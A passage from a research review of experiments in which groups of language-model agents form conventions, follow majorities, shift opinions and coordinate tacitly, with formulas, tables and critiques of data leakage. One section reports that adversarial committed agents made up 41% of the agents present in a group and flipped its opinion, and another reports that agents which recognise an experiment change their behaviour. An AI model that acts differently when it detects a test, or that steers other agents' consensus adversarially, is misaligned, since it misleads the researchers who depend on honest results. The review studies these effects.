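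With five committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent meets one of them in 5 of every 23 interactions on average, so about one of the five rounds in its memory is a mismatch. Whether one mismatch and four matches are enough to make an agent switch depends on the model and on the letters involved, which helps explain why the numbers differ so much.

The threshold can differ widely even within one model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated it for groups large enough that chance no longer matters, using names of emotions as the competing words. For one pair of words in a DeepSeek model, a committed 3% of the group is enough to tip it in one direction, but tipping it back takes more than 63%. For another pair, the figures are 21% and 29%. For a third, the group switches spontaneously in one direction, and no number of committed agents can bring it back.

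Bin Tareaf also found no common tipping point. Two of the twelve models switched conventions when 20% of the group was committed to an alternative, five needed 30% or more, and two kept their convention even at 40%. The other three formed no convention or weren't given this test. None of the tipping points fell in the human range, which Bin Tareaf puts at 21–25%.

### When every agent sees the whole group

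De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, asked how large a group can get before it fails to agree. The paper was first posted as a preprint in 2024 and was published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, so its models are old for such a recent publication. The newest of the ten models is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and several date from 2023.

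Half the group starts with opinion k and half with opinion z. The program picks one agent at a time and gives it a list of all the other agents, under random names, with their current opinions. The prompt calls these other agents "friends" and asks which opinion the agent wants to support. Agents have no memory and earn no reward, and the prompt doesn't instruct them to agree. The program also keeps swapping the two labels at random so that a preference for one letter can't decide the outcome.

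The state of the group is a single number, *m*, which is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picks the first opinion at each value of *m*, and fitted this curve:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

The parameter *β* is the majority force. At *β* = 0, agents choose at random, and the larger *β* is, the more reliably they follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group supports the first opinion, so that *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 0.5, an agent picks that opinion 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. With *β* = 1, it picks it 60% of the time, and the majority stays about the same size. With *β* = 3, it picks it 77% of the time, and the majority grows. When *β* is below 1, the group can therefore reach agreement only by chance.

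Full agreement takes more than that, because even when the whole group supports the first opinion, an agent still picks the second with a probability of about *e*^(−2*β*). A group of *N* agents therefore has roughly *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time and can agree completely only if that number is below about one. So *β* has to exceed ½ ln *N*, the same threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive by a more elaborate method. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

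For most models, the actual force, *β*, also falls as the group grows, while the required force rises. The two are equal at the critical group size, beyond which the time needed to reach agreement grows exponentially.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku | below 20 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested |

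Groups of 50 Claude 3 Opus agents reached agreement in all 20 runs, but the model was too expensive to test in larger groups. The evidence at the top of the table is also limited, because De Marzo and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo's agreement among 1,000 agents in only one run.

The formula isn't quite universal either. The preprint lists GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception because it tended to go slightly against small majorities, although *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that every model followed the same law. The formula also didn't describe Llama 3 70B's curve well for two of the five reworded prompts the researchers tried.

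The weaker models can identify the majority but are less likely to join it. To test whether the differences arose because weaker models lose count of a long list, De Marzo and colleagues asked each model for the most frequent letter in a sequence, without mentioning friends or opinions. On nearly balanced sequences of about 500 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o.

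This makes the comparison with people doubtful. A university press release, AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the 1,000 agents with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom someone can maintain relationships. But no people took part in this experiment, and picking the more popular of two letters from a complete list doesn't require a relationship with anyone. In comments to Dolan, De Marzo is more careful than the headline. He calls majority-following an ingredient of coordination that doesn't show whether agents reason about others' intentions.

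In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless letters with real opinions. This adds a term *h* for the model's own preference:

*P*(*m*) = ½ [tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the initial split. When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on self-identification from an even start, but almost always on biological sex classification if 90% held that view at the beginning. Committed agents could exploit this dependence on the initial split. When 35 of them joined such a group of 50 and later left, the group kept their opinion. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues write that "small numbers" of adversarial agents can do this, but in this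 example they made up 41% of the agents present.

Group size seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of experiment. Groups of 200 agree in the naming game, while Llama 3 70B agents that can see everyone's choice struggle to agree in groups larger than about 30. Flint and colleagues point out that the settings are fundamentally different. An agent that sees everyone's choices only has to join the larger side, so a convention doesn't need to spread from pair to pair. An agent in the naming game can't tell what the majority choice is, or even whether there is one. Its prompt also stays the same length as the group grows, whereas a list of everyone's opinions gets longer with each added agent. Agents in the naming game also rarely deviate once a letter has become established, because a Llama 3.1 agent that has matched on M twice in a row picks M again 99.9% of the time.

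## Does agreement come from the interaction or from the model's training?

The training data of the models in the naming game contains a great deal about people coordinating, and possibly about the naming game itself. The agents may agree because of their interaction, or because the models learned in training how such games end. Critics raised this problem in May 2025, the same month Ashery and colleagues published the convention experiment.

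### Did the program force the agreement?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. One is that a line in the experiment's code applies the classic game's rule of deleting all other words after a match. They argue that if an agent has only the matched word left, it is trivial that the agent picks it again.

They seem to have looked at the wrong file. The notes to cjbarrie's *AI-norms*, Barrie's own copy of the code, list that file among the scripts that generate data for the theoretical model, a simulation without language models that served as a comparison. In the main experiment, as Ashery and colleagues describe it, the program shows each agent the full pool of names in every round, regardless of which names the agent has matched on before. The results also fit this description. If the program had deleted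 names, a group in full agreement on Q would have had only Q left to choose, but groups of Llama 3.1 agents that start on Q drift to M without outside influence.

Oddly, the experimenters didn't point this out. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), they call the rule an integral part of the naming game and say they implemented it accordingly. They defend it by arguing that the real puzzle is how pairs with different words come to share one, and that a rule treating all words alike can't explain why some words win more often. This is a good defence of the theoretical model, but the language-model agents probably didn't need it.

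The objection would apply to the study by De Nobili and colleagues, whose program does delete words and asks the model only for a yes or no. The same rule produces agreement even without a language model. The number of pairings needed grows as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the group size, so a group twice as large needs about 2.8 times as many. Agreement in that design is therefore little evidence about the model, and only departures from the behavior without a model are informative.

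### Do the models recognise the game?

The other objection is harder to dismiss. Data leakage means that a test, or published results about it, is in a model's training data. Social scientists have written about coordination games for decades, so an agent may recognise the game and act out the published result. Barrie and Törnberg call this explanation observationally equivalent to emergence: both predict the same behaviour, so the behaviour can't show which is right. (Barrie and Törnberg's abstract of May 2025 goes further and calls leakage the better explanation, which doesn't follow from equivalence.)

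Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognise the game by giving 14 of them, all from 2025 or earlier, the rules from the experiment's prompt. They asked whether the set-up resembles any theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game will converge globally. Each model answered ten times. GPT-4.1 scored the answers and picked out passages as evidence, which Barrie and Törnberg used to check the scores by hand. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. They were worse at predicting the global outcome, though many still did so correctly. In the one answer printed in full, GPT-4.1 identifies the coordination game but doesn't mention the naming game, and it predicts rapid convergence on a single action.

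This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because only the first question requires knowledge of the literature. A model that had never read a paper on coordination could work out from the payoffs alone that it should repeat what worked. The third question is also worded as if the game converges. The test covers only some of the original models. It includes Llama 3 70B and a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not Llama 2 or Llama 3.1 70B, the model with the spontaneous switches from Q to M.

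As a precaution, Ashery and colleagues had rewritten the prompt in two other styles and replaced the letters with random six-character strings. The groups still reached agreement and still favoured some strings over others. Barrie and Törnberg respond, correctly, that disguising the words doesn't hide the structure of the game. They would find a completely new game more convincing, but it would need a new and correct theory of how people play it.

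### Which points in the reply work?

Flint Ashery and colleagues asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against a single player or a whole population. The models answered "a single player" all 40 times. This counts against the idea that agents steer the group towards a consensus they have read about, since an agent can't steer a group it doesn't know exists. The result isn't surprising, because the prompt mentions only "Player 2", but the agents saw the game presented the same way in the experiment.

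The reply also challenges GPT-4.1's prediction that rational players would stick with their first successful choice for the rest of the game. If agents 1 and 2 match on Q, agents 3 and 4 match on M, and all four keep their letters, the group never agrees, even though the same strategy works for a pair. This is a valid argument against agents that never switch. But Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeat a letter after a single match, as predicted. They depart from the prediction only by switching after a mismatch, which Barrie and Törnberg didn't ask about.

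The reply also cites the experiments with committed minorities. An agent reciting a fixed outcome would ignore a few dissenters, but these agents changed their choices when enough partners did. Several tipping points fell outside even the broad range of 10% to 40% that theory predicts, so it isn't accurate to write, as Flint Ashery and colleagues do, that the results matched human experiments and theoretical models. This mismatch helps their case, though, because models repeating published results should have produced tipping points closer to the published figures.

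The spontaneous switch from Q to M is the strongest evidence in the reply. It counts against both objections. A program that deleted names would make the switch impossible, and an agent that knew the textbook advice would keep a convention that everyone already follows.

Together, these points make it unlikely that the agents follow a script for the whole group, but each agent's habits, such as repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure, could still come from training. Ashery and colleagues accept this in their reply and call the first habit a natural inference from the prompt. This does little to weaken the claim of emergence, because under the definition used so far, the group-level pattern can be emergent wherever the local habits come from. The origin of the habits would matter more for a claim that the agents organise themselves the way people do. Barrie and Törnberg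 ask for evidence of that, while Ashery and colleagues write that they don't treat their agents as stand-ins for people. Leakage also occurs in people. Barrie and Törnberg cite a 1991 study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

Neither side can show whether a model that can identify the game when asked also uses that information when it plays. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest that the prompt may override what a model learned in training, but acknowledge that this is hard to test conclusively. In early 2024 they also ran informal tests with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. Most models' explanations cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. This is a reason to take leakage seriously in games with a famous result, although a model's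 explanation of its choices isn't reliable evidence of what caused them.

### Agreement can start from chance

Agents don't need to know anything about coordination to end up agreeing. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, describes each agent by its probabilities of using each word. The speaker picks a word at random according to these probabilities, and the listener shifts towards it:

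new probabilities = (1 − *α*) × old probabilities + *α* × word heard

Suppose every agent is equally likely to say "dog" or "cat", and *α* is 0.2. A listener that hears "cat" then says "cat" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. This makes it more likely to pass "cat" on, and chance events like this can add up to full agreement. If speakers could transmit their probabilities instead of a single word, a listener at 50–50 would hear 50–50 and stay there, and no convention would form.

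Tanaka also ran a version with GPT-4o agents and no rewards, so the model could not recognise a coordination game from payoffs in the prompt. In groups of 8, the winning word varied from run to run. In groups of 800, "cat" won every time because the model slightly preferred it. Flint and colleagues found the same effect of group size in games with rewards. So interaction can explain why groups reach agreement, but the model's training explains which option large groups choose.

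*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studied a naming game on small networks, tested for such preferences in 2,000 first choices among ten letters and found that the choices were close to uniform. But a preference may appear only after the first move, as it did with the Llama 3.1 agents.

### The initial-opinion test

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, June 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a test that doesn't depend on the first move, for discussions in which each agent states an opinion from 0 to 100. The researcher starts several groups at different average opinions, lets each group interact, and fits a straight line predicting the final average from the initial one (a linear regression). Groups that start higher should finish higher if the interaction determines the outcome, whereas all groups should finish at the same average if the model determines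 it.

The formula behind the test assumes that in each round an agent's new opinion is a weighted mix of three things: the neighbours' average (with weight *γ*), the agent's own initial opinion, and the answer *p* that the model gives when asked alone (with weight *η*). Once opinions stop changing, the final average *m*\* satisfies

*m*\* = *γm*\* + (1 − *γ* − *η*)*m*₀ + *ηp*

where *m*₀ is the initial average. Solving for *m*\* gives

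*m*\* = (1 − *k*)*m*₀ + *kp*, with *k* = *η* / (1 − *γ*)

The slope of the fitted line is 1 − *k*, so *k* measures how much of the outcome is due to the model's own answer.

For example, two groups could estimate the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water, for which *p* = 71, with one group starting at an average of 15 and the other at 90. They would finish at 15 and 90 if *k* = 0 (a slope of 1), at 43 and 80.5 if *k* = 0.5, and both at 71 if *k* = 1 (a slope of 0).

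Questions like this one also help separate real changes in opinion from effects of the scale. Groups that discuss whether the Earth is flat tend to finish near 0, the bottom of the scale, so the scale itself might be distorting the averages. That effect can't explain a group that climbs from 15 to 71.

Yang tested five models that were current in mid-2026, with three runs per combination of model and fact. These are the slopes:

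| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the human body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups end up at the model's own answer wherever they start, while Gemini groups stay close to their initial average even when it is badly wrong. The behavior of GPT-5.5 and Claude groups varies from fact to fact.

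For six broader claims, Yang reports the bias, which is the final average minus the initial one, from five runs on four of the models:

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
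| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the four debatable topics, the average barely moves. On the last two, it moves far towards rejecting the claim in the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups. The flat-Earth groups started at an average of about 48, and Claude's own answer is about 2, so *k* = 1 predicts a bias of −46, almost exactly the measured figure. DeepSeek's bias of −18.4 corresponds to a *k* of about 0.4.

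Yang labels a result an artifact of the model if its confidence interval excludes zero, but doesn't apply this rule consistently. DeepSeek's result on vaccines is −6.5 ± 1.8, which excludes zero, yet Yang labels it averaging. The size of the pull is therefore more informative than the label.

The label "genuine averaging" is also too strong for a slope near 1, because a group whose agents ignore each other keeps its average too, giving a slope of 1 and a bias of 0. To establish interaction, researchers must also show that the agents' opinions moved closer together. A slope near 0 is more conclusive, because it shows that the starting opinions made no difference.

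The same reasoning applies to the naming game. Llama 3.1 groups end on M whether they start on Q or on M, so their slope is zero. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite the spontaneous switch as evidence against data leakage, but it also suggests that the model, rather than the group's history, determines which letter wins. Both readings can be right, because the agents aren't repeating a published result, but training has left them with a bias towards M that shows up only once they interact. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents were equally hard to move off either letter, so their starting convention does matter.

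### The re-analysis of an older study

Yang presents the test as a correction of *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). In that study, ten GPT-3.5 agents with different personas and initial opinions wrote and read tweets in random pairs for 100 steps. A second model converted their reactions into opinions from −2 to +2. The groups moved towards the truth. Across 15 topics, their final average opinion was −1.33 when the prompt stated a false claim and +0.52 when it stated the true version.

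Yang argues that the study by Chuang and colleagues conflates real averaging on debatable claims with the pull of the model's own answer on settled facts. But Chuang and colleagues used only topics with a known answer, such as whether the sky is blue on a sunny day, and listed this as a limitation. They also attributed the result to the model's inherent bias, not to social influence. In their control, agents gave ten opinions without talking to anyone, and these opinions drifted towards the truth as well. Yang's "re-analysis" is a new experiment with newer models and mostly different topics.

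Chuang and colleagues had also varied the starting opinions about global warming. A group that unanimously believed warming was a hoax (+2) ended at −1.3. When the prompt instead stated that warming is real, a group that unanimously denied this (−2) moved only to −1.2. Their conclusion that the pull towards the truth is robust to the starting opinions is therefore too strong. Yang adds a way to measure the pull and evidence that it differs greatly between models.

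Other studies of opinions also find that the model has a strong influence. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared several mechanisms from classical models of opinion change, and a bias term specific to the language model and topic improved predictions the most. Llama 3.1 agents followed this bias almost exclusively, while Qwen3 agents gave the most weight to their neighbours' opinions. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that groups of agents from some model families move outside the range of their starting opinions. Averaging alone can't produce this, because opinions that all start between 40 and 60 can't average to 80.

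In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) trained a model further on strongly opinionated statements, including misinformation, and the point on which its dialogues converged shifted accordingly. This is more direct evidence than Barrie and Törnberg's questions provided that training can determine what agents agree on.

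### One neighbour and many

Yang also measured how strongly agents respond to each other. An agent sees a neighbour's opinion and states its own, and this is repeated for a range of neighbour opinions. The slope of the agent's answers against the neighbour's opinions is the coupling gain, which is 0 if the agent ignores the neighbour and 1 if it fully adopts the neighbour's opinion. DeepSeek had the highest coupling gain at 0.43, meaning that its opinion rises by about 4 points when a neighbour's rises by 10. It was followed by Qwen (0.28), Gemini (0.25), GPT-5.5 (0.18) and Claude (0.15).

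But an impersonal number has nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion. In this comparison, DeepSeek's figure was 0.47 for a neighbour and 0.50 for an impersonal number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The agents seem to treat a neighbour's opinion as one more piece of evidence, and these results can be explained without assuming that they think of the neighbour as someone with beliefs.

These figures don't predict how groups behave. Yang had groups of six agents discuss an issue in ordinary text. Claude and GPT-5.5, the two models that responded least to one neighbour, formed groups that converged, ending with average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed split, with spreads of 59 to 76, even though one of these models had responded most to one neighbour.

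How far an agent moves when it reads a whole group's written opinions was a better predictor of the final spread. This measure was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three. Across 16 models, its correlation with the final spread was −0.70, so groups of more responsive agents usually ended up closer together.

Part of the reversal comes from comparing responses to numbers with responses to text. When a single neighbour gives a written argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's coupling gain rises to 0.35 and DeepSeek's falls to 0.27, which already puts GPT-5.5 ahead. Format doesn't explain everything, because DeepSeek still changes its opinion in response to one written argument but hardly at all in response to several. Yang proves that no model of opinion change that adds up or averages the neighbours' influences can behave this way. The evidence that pairwise and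 group responses are generally opposed is weaker. Their correlation over 15 models is −0.48, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 7% of the time.

Flint and colleagues could predict large naming games from the choices of single agents because every interaction in that game is between two agents. Yang's results suggest that this method won't work for group discussions.

### How common are these problems?

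*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six conditions for using groups of language-model agents to draw conclusions about human societies:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from each other, for example in personas.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what other agents actually do, and not to figures invented by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they keep information from one round to the next.
- **Minimal-Control:** the prompt doesn't tell them to show the behaviour under study.
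- **Unawareness:** they can't tell which experiment they are in.
- **Realism:** the researchers compare the results with data about people, not just with another model.

In a version dated September 2026, the researchers applied these conditions to 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. They found that 91.1% of the studies broke at least one condition and only 14 met all six. Most studies met the first three, but only 46.7% met Minimal-Control, 37.7% met Unawareness and 36.1% met Realism. An earlier pilot had found violations in 35 of 39 papers.

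To test Unawareness, the researchers showed the studies' instructions to six recent models, which correctly identified the purpose 65.2% of the time. In the pilot, which used older models, the figure was 50.8%. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve, which is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of studies. The Minimal-Control figure is even less reliable, because it depends on language models' judgements of whether a prompt steers the agents. These judgements agreed only moderately with human ones, partly because the models tended to count an ordinary personality description as steering.

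Reruns of five published experiments are more persuasive than the audit. One experiment was about the spread of fake news, and its original prompt included an instruction for agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

Another rerun, which bears directly on data leakage, concerned social balance, the theory that a friend's enemy becomes an enemy. The original prompt made the theory easy to recognise, and some agents cited it by name in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom, and the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Hiding the purpose of the experiment lowered the share by 26 percentage points, while letting agents interact had almost no effect by itself. This suggests that the share didn't fall simply because the redesign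 made balance harder to achieve. So recognising an experiment can change what agents do, which Barrie and Törnberg suspected but didn't test.

Some results disappeared after the redesign, but in a simulation of growing friendship networks, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest.

The 91.1% is not the share of findings that are false, because a study can break Realism by lacking human data and still describe its agents correctly. The principles also explicitly exclude research on how groups of machines behave in their own right. The convention experiment is mostly research of this kind, except for its comparison with human tipping points.

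The researchers don't offer a way to remove a model's knowledge of famous experiments, but they suggest using models trained only on historical texts, such as those from before 1950. The naming game dates from the 1990s, so such a model couldn't have read about it. Existing historical models are small (4 to 13 billion parameters), but small models formed conventions in most of Bin Tareaf's runs. If groups of historical models also formed conventions, knowledge of published results couldn't explain it. But the models would still have learned from old books how people greet, copy and follow one another.

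## Can agents coordinate without communicating?

In the naming game, an agent can see its last five rounds. Two agents that play only once and can't exchange messages have no past rounds to learn from, so whatever makes their choices match must come from the models or the prompt. This makes one-shot games useful for testing whether agents reason about their partners, but two similar models can also match simply by giving similar answers.

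### Focal points

Suppose two people each name a whole number from 1 to 100, without talking, and win a prize if they name the same one. If they choose at random, they win 1% of the time. Real people do much better because many of them choose 1, 50 or 100.

The payoffs can't explain this, because all 100 matching pairs pay the same. The Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard tool, doesn't explain it on its own either. It is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both players naming 7 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to another number loses the prize. The same is true of 50 and every other number.

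The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate without communicating by looking for an option that stands out, called a focal point. He asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't arrange it beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. A library would work just as well if both people chose it, but Grand Central stands out because it is a traditional meeting place. It stands out only to people who know that, so a focal point depends on what the players have in common.

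Economists disagree about how people find focal points. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player works out what the other would pick if they didn't think much about it, and picks that. In team reasoning, a player looks for the rule that would work best if both followed it. If the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, a player who thinks about what most people like might choose Florida, while a player looking for a rule might choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

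Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2008), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so they concluded that people's reasoning depends on the situation. Bardsley and Ule, in *Focal Points Revisited*, later found that team reasoning fitted the most common behaviour in a new set of games, with some variation they couldn't explain. So a match between two people doesn't show that each predicted what the other was thinking.

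### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually measure this kind of agreement with the coordination index. If *n* players answer the same question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

CI = Σⱼ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

This index is the probability that two different players, drawn at random from the group, chose the same option. Suppose five players split three to two. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to draw one player and then another. Both players chose the more popular option in 3 × 2 = 6 of these draws, and both chose the other option in 2 × 1 = 2. The index is therefore (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4.

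The normalised coordination index multiplies the 0.4 by the number of options, because the same figure is a better result when there are more options. Random choices then score 1 on average, and full agreement scores the number of options. With five options, the three-to-two split scores 2.0, twice the level of chance. With two options it scores 0.8, which is below chance because three to two is the most even split five players can produce.

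### People and models on the same questions

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There are 14 questions from each city, and each one is a short list of options. Players answer under one of three instructions:

- **Pick:** choose any option and earn its points, whatever anyone else does.
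- **Guess:** guess what a partner chooses, and earn points only for a correct guess.
- **Coordinate:** choose an option, and earn points only if the partner chooses the same one.

In the basic prompts, the partner is "another LLM". Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options. The table shows average normalised scores for people and for two families of models from 2024: three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and two versions of Qwen with 72 billion. Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers within each family. The last column is the difference between the "coordinate" and "pick" scores.

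| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 | +0.73 |
| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 | +0.22 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 | +0.15 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 | +0.98 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 | +0.29 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 | +0.15 |

The models beat people in nearly every cell, and their lead is largest under "pick", where there is nothing to coordinate. People who only have to pick follow their own tastes, so their answers are barely more alike than random ones. When they need to match someone, they change their answers, and their scores rise a lot. The models' scores hardly change, because most of their agreement is already present under "pick". Aharon and colleagues write of a "remarkable ability to coordinate without communication", which seems too generous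 for these scores.

Some of the agreement may also come from the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the lists to control for this, but they used only three orders. A model that always chose the first item would pick at most three different options in its 90 runs, so two of its runs would match about a third of the time or more. With five options, it would get a normalised score of at least 1.6, even with no sense of which option stands out.

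The Nottingham results are also reported inconsistently. According to the main text, people clearly outperform the models there under "guess" and "coordinate". That comparison pools seven models from three families, which could explain the models' lower scores. But Aharon and colleagues also write that people still do better when the models come from one family, and their figures for Llama contradict this.

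### Why copies of a model match

Suppose models A and B are each asked to choose an evening, and neither considers its partner. A picks Saturday 90% of the time and Monday 10% of the time, while B does the reverse. Two copies of A match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and so do two copies of B, but A and B match only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

When Aharon and colleagues compared models only with others of the same family, scores rose on every task. They attribute the rise to less varied output, since the models had no new information about their partners. This similarity is a disadvantage in Riedl's guessing game, where identical agents can't reach most targets.

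Agents that match because they are similar may still be reasoning about their partners. Under cognitive hierarchy theory, an agent that correctly expects its partner to share its inclinations should stick with its first choice, so its score would be the same with or without that reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers need players whose first choices differ, such as a person and a model, or two agents with different personas.

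### What stands out to a model

The models did badly on some questions, which shows that they don't always find the same things salient as people do. In one Nottingham question, the options are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who have to match another person's answer overwhelmingly choose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers.

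The models did worse on the question about Florida and Ontario. People mostly chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first item in the list. Aharon and colleagues call this habit largely uninformative, which is true when the partner's list is in a different order. But the models aren't told in the prompt that the lists are shuffled, and if both players saw the same order, the first item would be a good focal point.

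When people tried to guess which of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 a partner would choose, they favoured 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number, but that makes it a focal point only for players who check for primes. When people had to coordinate on one of champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy, nearly all chose money (a normalised score of 4.33). The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when they picked without trying to coordinate.

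Aharon and colleagues ran OpenAI's two GPT-oss models, released in 2025, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't consistently improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a longer and longer justification and then chose the first option anyway. This isn't surprising if the difficulty is a lack of shared background, since a traveller who has never heard of Grand Central won't choose it as a meeting place by thinking harder about New York.

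### Does a hint about culture help?

Aharon and colleagues also tried adding hints to the prompts. A hint to choose an option that differs from all the others had little effect on average, as did a list of four properties that can make an option stand out. A third hint, called "culture", worked better. For the Nottingham questions, it tells the model that it is in Nottingham and that its partner is a human from there.

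With this hint, Qwen's "coordinate" score rose from 1.92 to 2.80 in Amsterdam and from 2.14 to 2.31 in Nottingham. Llama's rose from 2.24 to 2.59 in Amsterdam and from 2.50 to 2.66 in Nottingham. On the question about days of the week, the models now chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74 out of 5.

The hint also changes the partner from a language model to a local person. The people in the original experiments had human partners, so the basic prompts had given the models a different problem. Scores under "pick" rose as well, from 1.77 to 2.98 for Qwen in Amsterdam, even though that version has no partner. The hint therefore seems to narrow the models' answers whether or not they have anyone to match.

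It can also narrow them to the wrong answer. With the hint and high reasoning effort, the larger GPT-oss model often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, and picked red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Both choices are well informed, but a person from Nottingham who is thinking of the year 2000 won't match them.

The hint to choose something different has the same weakness. In the Florida question, it led the models to choose Ontario almost exclusively, which raised their "guess" score to 4.75, compared with 2.77 for people. Models that all choose Ontario coordinate well with each other but badly with people who choose Florida. A high coordination index doesn't reveal this because it measures only agreement within one group.

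A more direct test is to mix people and models. Aharon and colleagues compared samples of human answers with samples that combined answers from people and from the larger GPT-oss model. These are the changes in the normalised score under "coordinate" when the model's answers are added:

| | Basic prompt | "Culture" hint | "Choose something different" hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | −0.54 | −0.09 | +0.01 |
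| Nottingham | −0.87 | −0.49 | −1.04 |

In Nottingham, people score 2.18 when paired with each other, but would score only about 1.3 with a model given the basic prompt, which is not much better than when people follow their own tastes. The "culture" hint would recover almost half of the loss, but a person would still do better with another person.

### Sharing out discs

A second game in the same study adds a conflict of interest. In the Bargaining Table, two players occupy different squares of a 9 × 9 board that also holds several discs, each with a value. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Each player wants as many discs as possible, but both lose value when they claim the same one.

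The obvious focal point is distance, with each disc going to whoever is closer. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss's choices with those students had made in an earlier experiment. Pairs of students earned a combined average of 51.5 points. When the model replaced the player called Blue, the total rose to 60.8, so the model coordinated better with people than people did with each other. But a simple program that gives every disc to the nearest player, without modelling the other player's thinking, reached 65.6 in the same role.

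Model size mattered more than reasoning effort here. With the basic prompt, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter models both earned about 28.5 points for themselves, but their human partners averaged 18.8 points with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one, probably because the larger model competed for fewer discs.

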